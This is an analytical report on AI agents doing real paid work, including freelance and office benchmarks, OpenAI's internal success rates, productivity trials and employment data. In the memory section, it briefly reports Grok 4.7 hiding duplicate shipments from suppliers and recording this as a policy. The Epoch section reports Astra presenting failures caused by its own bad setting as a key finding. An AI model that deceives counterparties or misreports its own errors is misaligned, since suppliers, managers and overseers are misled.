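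Running many copies and working long hours help with different work. Suppose the monthly close takes the accountant 40 hours, half of it in steps that must be done in order. Sixty-four copies working office hours, and no faster than she is at each step, could finish the other half in about 20 minutes. They would still need 20 hours, or two and a half working days, for the sequential steps, so by Amdahl's law they would less than double the speed. Working through the night would let them finish those steps by early the next morning. Long hours are therefore most useful for work that an employer can't divide, provided the agent stays reliable and doesn't have to wait for anyone.

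Running more copies also costs more money. Latent Space put Astra's price at about $6 an hour for a single agent, but often ran 20 to 50 at once. The $6 covers only the text the model writes. On the Bun port, the agents wrote 690 million tokens but read more than 100 times as many, mostly text they had already read. At Astra's price for written text, the writing would account for only about a fifth of Sumner's bill.

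### Learning on the job

An employee's work usually improves over her first six months. After a few closes, the accountant knows which supplier sends duplicate bills and how much explanation the bank wants. She also gets faster and asks her manager fewer questions. A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same while people use it. Anything it learns at work has to be in its context window or in files it can read.

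Models learn within a run. In its best run on the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the human participant never noticed. But the model began each of its five runs with no memory of the others. A person running the machine for the fifth time would already know to wait for the delivery.

Memory features are meant to close this gap. In its next session, the model can read about the duplicate bills in its notes or search for an old conversation about the lease. But someone has to decide what to write down, and the model has to consult it at the right time. Sonnet wrote a long summary every simulated day and never reread one, although writing them may have helped it think. Notes can also preserve bad habits. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers and recorded this in its notes as a policy.

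Dwarkesh Patel thinks notes are a poor substitute for practice. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No instructions would be good enough for a student to play well at the first attempt. He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements.

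The saxophone may be a harder case than accounting, because much of what an accountant learns on the job is facts that would each fit in a sentence. A model that can already do the bookkeeping may need only those facts. Notes are also easier to share than experience. If one agent finds that a supplier sends duplicate bills, every copy can have that information the same day, whereas an employee who leaves takes most of what she knows with her.

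A firm can also get better results by switching models. GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524 on Vending-Bench 2, and Astra, released about five months later, made twice as much. Few employees double their results in their first five months. But a new model has no more information about the firm's own suppliers than the old one did, and it can be worse at a particular job, as Opus 5.5 was. The firm therefore has to repeat its tests with the new model before trusting it with the work.

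Tests rarely measure any of this. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on another simulated vending business, notes that most evaluations of agents end when a task or conversation does, though newer "continual learning" benchmarks test whether agents turn experience into reusable skills. An employer could simply compare how much help the agent needs in month six with how much it needed in month one.

Suppose a manager spends 12 hours helping a new accountant with her first close, and 30% less time each month after that. Checking an agent's close takes him 6 hours every month.

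| | New accountant | Agent that doesn't improve |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's hours in month 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Manager's hours in month 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Total after 6 months | 35 | 36 |
| Total after 12 months | 39 | 72 |

The agent takes less of the manager's time than the accountant does in the first two months, but by the end of the sixth it has taken slightly more in total. If good notes cut the time he spends checking by even 10% a month, the agent's total for the year would fall from 72 hours to 43, almost the same as the accountant's.

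## Testing AI on whole pieces of paid work

Freelance projects are good tests of whether AI can do a complete job, because each one has a client's instructions, a finished product and a price. Several groups now give agents whole projects or office assignments and judge the results by professional standards. The best scores from the second half of 2026 range from 16% to 75%, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose and graded the tasks.

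### 240 freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. According to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the team hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Of the 550 projects collected this way, 207 passed several rounds of review. The team found the other 33 elsewhere online or commissioned them.

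Each project consists of a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. One brief is for five short 3D animations of earbuds, based on a few pictures. Another is for furniture plans and bathroom designs for a flat, based on a scanned floor plan and some photographs. According to the professionals, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

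The researchers tried detailed marking schemes first, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They now have three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. If the professional's version has a small flaw, the evaluators forgive a similar flaw in the AI's.

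Pairs of evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because they would both fail nearly everything. The researchers' other checks are more convincing. They re-examined every success, and when they re-marked a random sample of 50 projects themselves, they found no work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

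### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5% of the set. These cheaper-than-average projects were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

Many failures would have been obvious to anyone who opened the files. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI products, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies between files in 15% (a product could have more than one fault). An agent might deliver eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or a house that looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially work that someone has to watch or play. The successes included sound effects for a video game, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

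The latest results, from July 2026, are much better. The rates in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the project counts are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous best) | 4.2% | 10 |
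| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so 15.8% is probably already too low for the best of them.

Part of the increase since 2025 comes from changes in how the agents were run. In the first round, agents that operated a desktop had one hour by default, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor for the projects that needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 worked in the same scaffold, so the gap between them is better evidence of progress in the models themselves.

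A client who gives every project to Fable 5 first, and hires a freelancer when it fails, avoids the freelancer's fee 15.8% of the time. At the average price, this is worth about $100 per project, so the client saves money overall only if the attempt and the check together cost less than that. They may well cost more, since the budget is up to $150 per attempt. The saving would also be smaller if Fable 5 succeeded mostly at cheap projects, as Manus did.

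Work that fails has also improved. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design looks far better than earlier models' designs, and you can see that the prongs are carelessly shaped only up close. A client would still reject the design, but a jeweller might find it useful as a draft.

### Longer projects weren't harder

The time horizon relies on AI success rates falling as tasks take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed level or rose slightly with longer tasks. The Center for AI Safety explains that current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but fail at some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game. The center therefore doesn't report time horizons for the benchmark.

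The 38 successes are too few to show exactly how flat the line is. Suppose Fable 5 succeeds at 16% of projects of median length. With a slope as steep as the one for METR's tasks, it would succeed at about 36% of projects a tenth as long and 6% of those ten times as long. With the gentle slope that Mertens and colleagues found in ordinary office tasks, the figures would be 20% and 13%. The data should be enough to rule out the steep slope, but they can't distinguish the gentle one from a flat line.

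These projects also don't test endurance the way a month-end close does. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at the ten public projects and concluded that multimedia work takes people so long mainly because it has many fiddly details. The freelancer who made the earbud animations reported spending 60 hours on them. Much of that time may have gone on steps that don't depend closely on one another, like the accountant's 500 unrelated invoices.

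### An automated judge that passed too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an agent to judge the work automatically. It opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned its strictness on four earlier models until it passed about 3% of their work, as human evaluators had. They then used it on two newer models.

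| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's pass rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. It must have wrongly passed at least about 12% of GPT-5.5's failures and 11% of Opus 4.8's, and more if it rejected any projects that people had passed. For the earlier models, that share can't have been much above 3%. When real successes are rare, a judge that wrongly passes one failure in nine produces more false successes than real ones.

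GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows what such a judge can miss. The brief called for realistic pictures of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model that didn't match it. To catch this, the judge has to open the model in 3D software and look around. Agents are especially bad at operating such software, so the judge tends to fail where the worker does. Earlier models' work was often bad enough to reject at a glance, so tuning the judge on it didn't reveal this weakness.

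The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An automated judge can therefore help a developer compare two models, even if a client can't rely on it to decide whether to pay for the work. The same caution applies to GDPval-AA, whose ratings also come from AI judges.

### Epoch AI's own office work

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an early trial in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that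 each model got a workspace, its own Google account and about as much context as a new hire gets. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. But Epoch would hand over a task only if the work met all of the criteria, and it would have rejected each of these products or sent it back for revision. The missing 35% may also be the harder part. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions, but they had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

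One of Astra's mistakes would be particularly easy to miss. In a small experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A new researcher could easily choose the wrong limit too, but most would check the settings before reporting such a result. A manager who read only the write-up would see a clear conclusion and might plan the next experiment around it. This single case doesn't show how often Astra makes such mistakes.

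Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style, but it crammed so much information into its chart that the chart was hard to read. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same assignment. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that requires taste or judgement.

Epoch had already removed one task because AI could do it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch had kept the task as a twelfth and AI had earned full marks, the leaders' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%, and AI could have taken over one task instead of none. Mazeika and colleagues also left out most kinds of writing, partly because AI could already do many such projects. These exclusions keep the tests useful for tracking new models but make the scores lower than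 AI's success rate across all paid work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two in its title, on work from Epoch's own office. None could do the work unaided to Epoch's standard for employees. Yet the two models in the title lead the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index, and Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

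### Tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers

Researchers have also tested agents in simulated workplaces. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) modeled a small software company, and the best agent tested completed 30% of the tasks. That score is now out of date, but the design is still interesting. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the agent used the company's chat, file storage, project management and code hosting, and could message colleagues played by language models. A script gave partial credit for reaching certain checkpoints.

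*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, had teams of experienced professionals act out client projects for five to ten days each. In one, a team of consultants planned a wellness company's international expansion. They took roles such as partner, analyst and customer, sent emails, did research, and made spreadsheets and slides. 33 of these projects became the settings for 480 tasks. Each setting contains 166 files on average, many of them irrelevant to any given task.

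In one short example, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio. It must find the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts, which are separate files, then divide one by the other. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require only a written reply. When other experts tried 96 of the tasks, they took about 1.4 hours per task on average.

An AI model marks each answer against about four required criteria per task, and the agent passes only if its answer meets them all. Vidgen and colleagues checked 747 of these marks against experts' and found 98.5% correct. This judge has a much easier task than the one for the Remote Labor Index, because it only has to read an answer to see whether the ratio is right. But the agents in that check dated from around the start of 2026 and failed 72% of the criteria. Given what happened with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, repeating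 the check with stronger agents would be sensible.

At launch in January 2026, the best score was 24.0%, for Gemini 3 Flash. By September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 73.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The leaderboard now links to a revised set of tasks, so the January and September scores aren't strictly comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that Mercor runs models at their maximum reasoning effort with the latest version of its tools, so scores from other set-ups aren't comparable with the leaderboard either. Still, a threefold rise in eight months is too large to come from set-up alone.

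Mercor has a separate test of accounting tasks, which involve accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. The best score on that test is 61.8%, for Opus 5.5, so the accountant's employer shouldn't assume that the 75.5% applies to her work.

### How "professional work" can score 16%, 65% and 75%

| | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's office tasks | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Freelance projects, mostly for real clients | Epoch's own work | Professionals wrote them around staged projects |
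| Instructions | Client's brief and the necessary files | About what a new hire would get | A short request and many files, some irrelevant |
| Tools | Desktop with over 30 professional programs | A workspace and a Google account | Office applications, no web search |
| Grader | Three people, using a professional's work for comparison | Epoch, using its standards for employees | An AI model, using a list of must-haves |
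| Pass rule | A reasonable client would accept the work | Every item met, but the score gives partial credit | Every must-have met |
| Best score | 15.8% (July 2026) | 65% (October 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) |

The models in the table are from different months, but this explains little of the spread in scores. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both the Remote Labor Index (4%) and APEX-Agents (30%).

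The way of counting makes a big difference. Vidgen and colleagues scored Gemini 3 Flash on the same 480 tasks in four ways:

| What counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Average share of must-haves met | 39.5% |
| All must-haves met at least once in eight attempts | 36.7% |
| All must-haves met in a single attempt | 24.0% |
| All must-haves met in all eight attempts | 13.4% |

Epoch's 65% is an average share of items, like the figure in the first row, while 15.8% and 75.5% are shares of whole tasks that passed. If Epoch had counted only work it would accept without changes, the leaders would have scored zero. So the office tasks are the hardest of the three under a strict pass rule, although the published scores make them look moderately difficult.

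The large gap that remains is between the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, both of which count only complete successes. The form of the work is a more likely cause than its length. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people many times as long as the APEX tasks, but within the index, longer projects weren't harder. Most APEX tasks end in a few sentences of text, whereas a freelance project may end in a set of animations that have to match one another. Even on APEX-Agents, the three best agents at launch scored five to seven percentage points lower when they had to create or edit a file.

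A list of must-haves can also leave out things a client would judge, because it covers only what its writer thought of. On APEX-Agents, a memo with the right ratio passes even if its layout is ugly. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart might have passed too if the list had required only that the chart contain certain figures.

The choice of tasks affects how quickly scores rise. The professionals who wrote the APEX tasks could try them on leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and make them harder. This lowers the first scores, which may then rise quickly if later models don't share the earlier models' weaknesses. A rise from 24% to 75.5% therefore doesn't mean that AI's share of a banker's work has tripled.

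None of the tests measures what a median worker would score. For the Remote Labor Index, the researchers kept only projects where the professional's work was good enough, so that work passes by definition. A second freelancer who had the same brief but couldn't ask the client questions would presumably fail some of them, so the human score to compare AI against should be below 100%. Nobody knows how far below.

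### Design projects, small samples and better scaffolds

Critics of the Remote Labor Index most often complain that it contains so much design and media work. Evaluators must be able to view each product in a web browser, and the researchers left out work that involves a team, conversations with the client or a long wait for results. This excludes customer service, project management and software that runs on a server. Brand and Burnham point out that remote labour includes far more than the index represents. Mazeika and colleagues reply that earlier tests concentrated on software and writing, where AI is strongest, although most kinds of freelance work are neither. Both points are fair. The 15.8% is useful evidence for an agency that makes product videos, but very weak evidence about how well AI can do bookkeeping.

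Even combined, the available tests would leave most work uncovered. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to O*NET's task lists and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. In six of the 22 job families, no task had five or more test questions.

The samples are also small. With 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which could easily be chance. The difference between 2.5% and 15.8% is too big to be chance, but it also reflects the change of scaffold.

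Scaffolds tend to improve after a benchmark comes out, so early scores often underestimate what models can do. Brand and Burnham thought the first Remote Labor Index results were especially affected, because agents had little time and their computers had little of the relevant software. They also suspected that APEX-Agents held models back by giving them dozens of special tools for jobs they could have done with ordinary code. Even in the July set-up, the agents work on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or Fusion 360, two programs designers commonly use, so they have to use free alternatives.

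In all three tests, the agent also works alone from start to finish. A freelancer would normally show the client a draft, and the client would immediately notice an eight-second video. Such feedback could raise AI's success rate considerably, but it would also take up the client's time. On the other hand, the agent doesn't have to find out what a vague client wants. TheAgentCompany did include simulated colleagues the agent could ask. Because the tasks are so self-contained, Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores on such tests would mostly change how professionals work, with more of their time spent planning, delegating and checking.

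Eleven tasks from one small research organisation can't show how well AI does office work in general. But Epoch wanted to know whether it could hand over those particular tasks, so it didn't need a representative sample. The accountant's employer could run the same kind of test with last year's closes, because he has the original documents and her finished accounts, and he knows which mistakes would have mattered to the bank. He should run each close several times. To make the test fair, he should tell the agent as much about the warehouse lease as he would tell a new accountant.

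## Checking the claim against workplaces

Epoch's trial covered only 11 tasks because its staff had to prepare and grade each one. An AI developer can study far more tasks, since its researchers give work to agents all day and the software records what happens. The people who assign these tasks need the results, and nobody has tidied up the instructions for a test.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

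In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the basic method. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and the estimated time a human would need serves as a measure of difficulty. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. If a quarter of outcomes were uncertain, a measured success rate of 46% could correspond to a true rate of about 35% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

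EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed what they gave the agents. Researchers who learn what agents do badly will stop asking for it, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. Those who come to trust the agents may try harder tasks, which lowers the rate.

Counting only unaided work is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the total success rate on these tasks was more than twice the unaided rate. Some interventions probably rescued an agent that was stuck, and others may only have told it about a change of plan. A human colleague would also ask a question or two during a day's work. Without a comparable figure for people, 46% doesn't show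 how an agent compares with a typical researcher.

The same September report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures don't contradict this, because an intern gets help and a system that can do a task may still fail at it most of the time. But a manager who hears "intern" may expect the system to complete a day's work without help more than 35% of the time.

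Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. Some of the gap may come from differences in task length. Monitoring also suits a worker who never gets tired, because faults can appear at any hour, whereas code that serves models has to be correct and fast under heavy use.

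At the prices in the earlier reliability example, an agent with a 46% success rate saves money only if the check misses at most about 3.5% of its failures. OpenAI's researchers can probably meet that standard for much of their code. They also have more practice with agents than most people, so an ordinary office might have less success with similar work.

The researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For a team of ten, that makes the agents worth about four colleagues. But they don't work much like four colleagues. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had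 daily peaks of at least four agents at once. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". At list prices, the median researcher's usage in October would have cost $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam compares these internal results, the task lengths at which agents reach 80% success in real use at OpenAI and Google, with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. Direct measurements of the longest horizons are unreliable, so he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the length of task a model can complete by METR's method. When he matches the models, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, the ratios are 111 and 114.

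He also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those internal figures are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, whose data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. If he used the same internal figures for the matched comparison, the benchmark-based horizons there were a little over six hours.

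OpenAI's published percentages provide a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. The check places each of the two October results at the middle of its time band on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws METR's logistic curve through them. The curve crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure, but it requires extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in either band. Rounding in the percentages alone could put the result anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes.

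The benchmark side of the comparison is less certain. In METR's newest tests, the best models appear to have a 50% horizon of about a working week. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it typically was in the first results, it is now about eight hours. An eight-hour horizon supports the matched comparison, with its ratio of 33, but makes 26.7 hours look much too long.

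Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The same rough method gives March horizons of 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter, which is less than the rounding error. The published figures therefore show fairly rapid improvement at 50% but are too imprecise to show much about progress at 80%.

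In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. Converting the index into a horizon is risky, since a small error in the index can become a large error in hours. But METR's own tests point to a similar 80% horizon for the best models, so the choice of index can't explain most of a 33-fold gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he uses. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months even at METR's current pace. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models score too close together on most tests for an 18-month lead to be plausible. But Naam is right that outsiders lack the data to rule one out. Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the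 evidence that METR had found most informative.

What Anthropic has published doesn't settle the matter, because it measures something else. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could soon be improving itself with little human help. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

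That reading can be partly right even if Naam is too. Agents can speed up a research team considerably while failing at more than half of their longer tasks, provided people catch the failures and the successes save enough time. But if Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, output would have risen by a factor of only 1.35. Most of the acceleration must have come from help with the other 74%, or from something besides saved labour, such as more computing power. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, is more cautious about the company's own research. It reports that some parts of the work are becoming automated, but that there has been "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

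The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't access, or to get a good result from an idea that doesn't work. But METR's tasks all have solutions. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that the same share of OpenAI's tasks is impossible at every length, then refitting the October curve to the rest.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the others |
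|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 44 minutes |

Even if one task in five were impossible, correcting for this would reduce Naam's ratio only from 33 to about 12.

A larger part of the gap may come from differences in whose time is measured. METR times newcomers to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, the same task counts as much shorter. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff, though on only a handful of repairs. Dividing 33 by that difference leaves a gap of about 2- to 7-fold. Still, the 33-fold ratio doesn't mean that agents are 33 times less capable at work than in tests.

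The shorter horizon is more useful to an employer, who wants to know how much of his accountant's time an agent can save. She already knows the books, so giving the agent a task that would take a newcomer eight hours may save her only half an hour.

### More code, but not as much more software

Even a correct record of completed tasks wouldn't show whether a team gets more done, because people spend time writing instructions and checking results. The best-known attempt to measure AI's overall effect on productivity is now too old to be a guide to current AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI.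 When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The mistaken belief is the more lasting result, since many estimates of AI's value still come from asking users. The survey can't show whether OpenAI's researchers are right that agents are worth 40% of their team.

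METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These results suggest an improvement, but both confidence intervals include zero effect.

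METR thinks the trial probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them unaided. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If she holds back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the measured saving on the remaining 70 tasks is only 7%.

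Agents that work alone also make time harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one task and then turns to another task is working on both at once, so neither has a clear duration. Measuring output per week avoids this problem, if a researcher can find a good measure of output.

One possible measure of output is the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

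The lack of extra reversals is good evidence that the developers didn't flood the firm with broken code. But they had a target of twice as many changes, which they could help meet by splitting large changes in two or making small improvements that nobody would have bothered with before. A change that works may also never be reversed, even if few people need it. Similarly, if the accountant's employer judged her by the number of ledger entries, she could double that number without closing the books any sooner.

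MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's law can explain how the figures fit together. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30% when coding makes up about 36% of the work. Deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users would make up the other 64%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. The 180% is an upper figure, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Other explanations are possible, such as developers writing code that never becomes part of a finished product.

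Downloads depend on demand as well as on the quality of the software. Ten new invoicing apps may be as good as the ten that already exist, but small businesses don't need twice as many. Flat downloads are therefore weak evidence against AI's ability to write software, though they give some reason to doubt that doubling output would double revenue.

The port of Bun had few of these obstacles. The product already had users, a complete set of tests replaced much of the human review, and nobody had to decide what to build. It is therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but a poor guide to how much a typical team's output will rise.

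### Call centres and young workers

If AI could replace typical employees cheaply, employers should eventually need fewer people for the same work. Call centres are an obvious test because the work happens on a computer or phone and companies already sell AI customer service agents. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

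In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. An employment total would not show this loss of income, because someone who takes a lower-paid job still counts as employed.

Contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines, a major centre of the industry, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figures in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). This growth doesn't fit a simple account of AI replacing workers, but the total includes office work other than calls. Companies may also have moved jobs there from more expensive countries. In that case, local employment could grow while AI reduced the number of workers needed worldwide.

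The size of a decline in employment isn't enough to determine how much work AI does. If customers ask for the same amount of help as before and other productivity stays the same, AI has to take over 5.3% of the work to explain Revelio's figure. If demand has risen by 25%, it has to take over 24%. AI might also have had no effect if better websites or a weaker economy reduced the number of calls.

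Even an exact measure of how much work AI had taken over wouldn't show why the amount was low. The AI might be unable to do more, or firms might not yet have bought it, connected it to their records or changed their procedures. Payroll data look the same in both cases. OpenAI's task data are better for separating the two because its researchers use agents every day and have every reason to make them work, so slow adoption can't explain why an agent fails at a task it has been given.

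The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks US employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. These firms had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The lab's summer 2026 report gives yearly growth rates since then.

| Age group | Occupations least exposed to AI | Occupations most exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

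The rates for young workers, compounded until April 2026, amount to a fall of about 12% in the most exposed occupations and a rise of about 7% in the least exposed. Young software developers and customer service workers saw large declines. But workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample when ChatGPT came out, so the effect on the total is small. The sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years, and new firms might use AI most.

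The lab also compared occupations by how people use Claude. Employment of young workers shrank or grew more slowly where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but showed no clear pattern where they mostly work on tasks together with Claude. This is consistent with AI replacing some junior work, though the correlation could have other causes.

Other researchers disagree about the cause. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same pattern by age, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work, which is common in many of the same occupations. Tucker (2026) found that some of the trends may have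 begun before ChatGPT was released.

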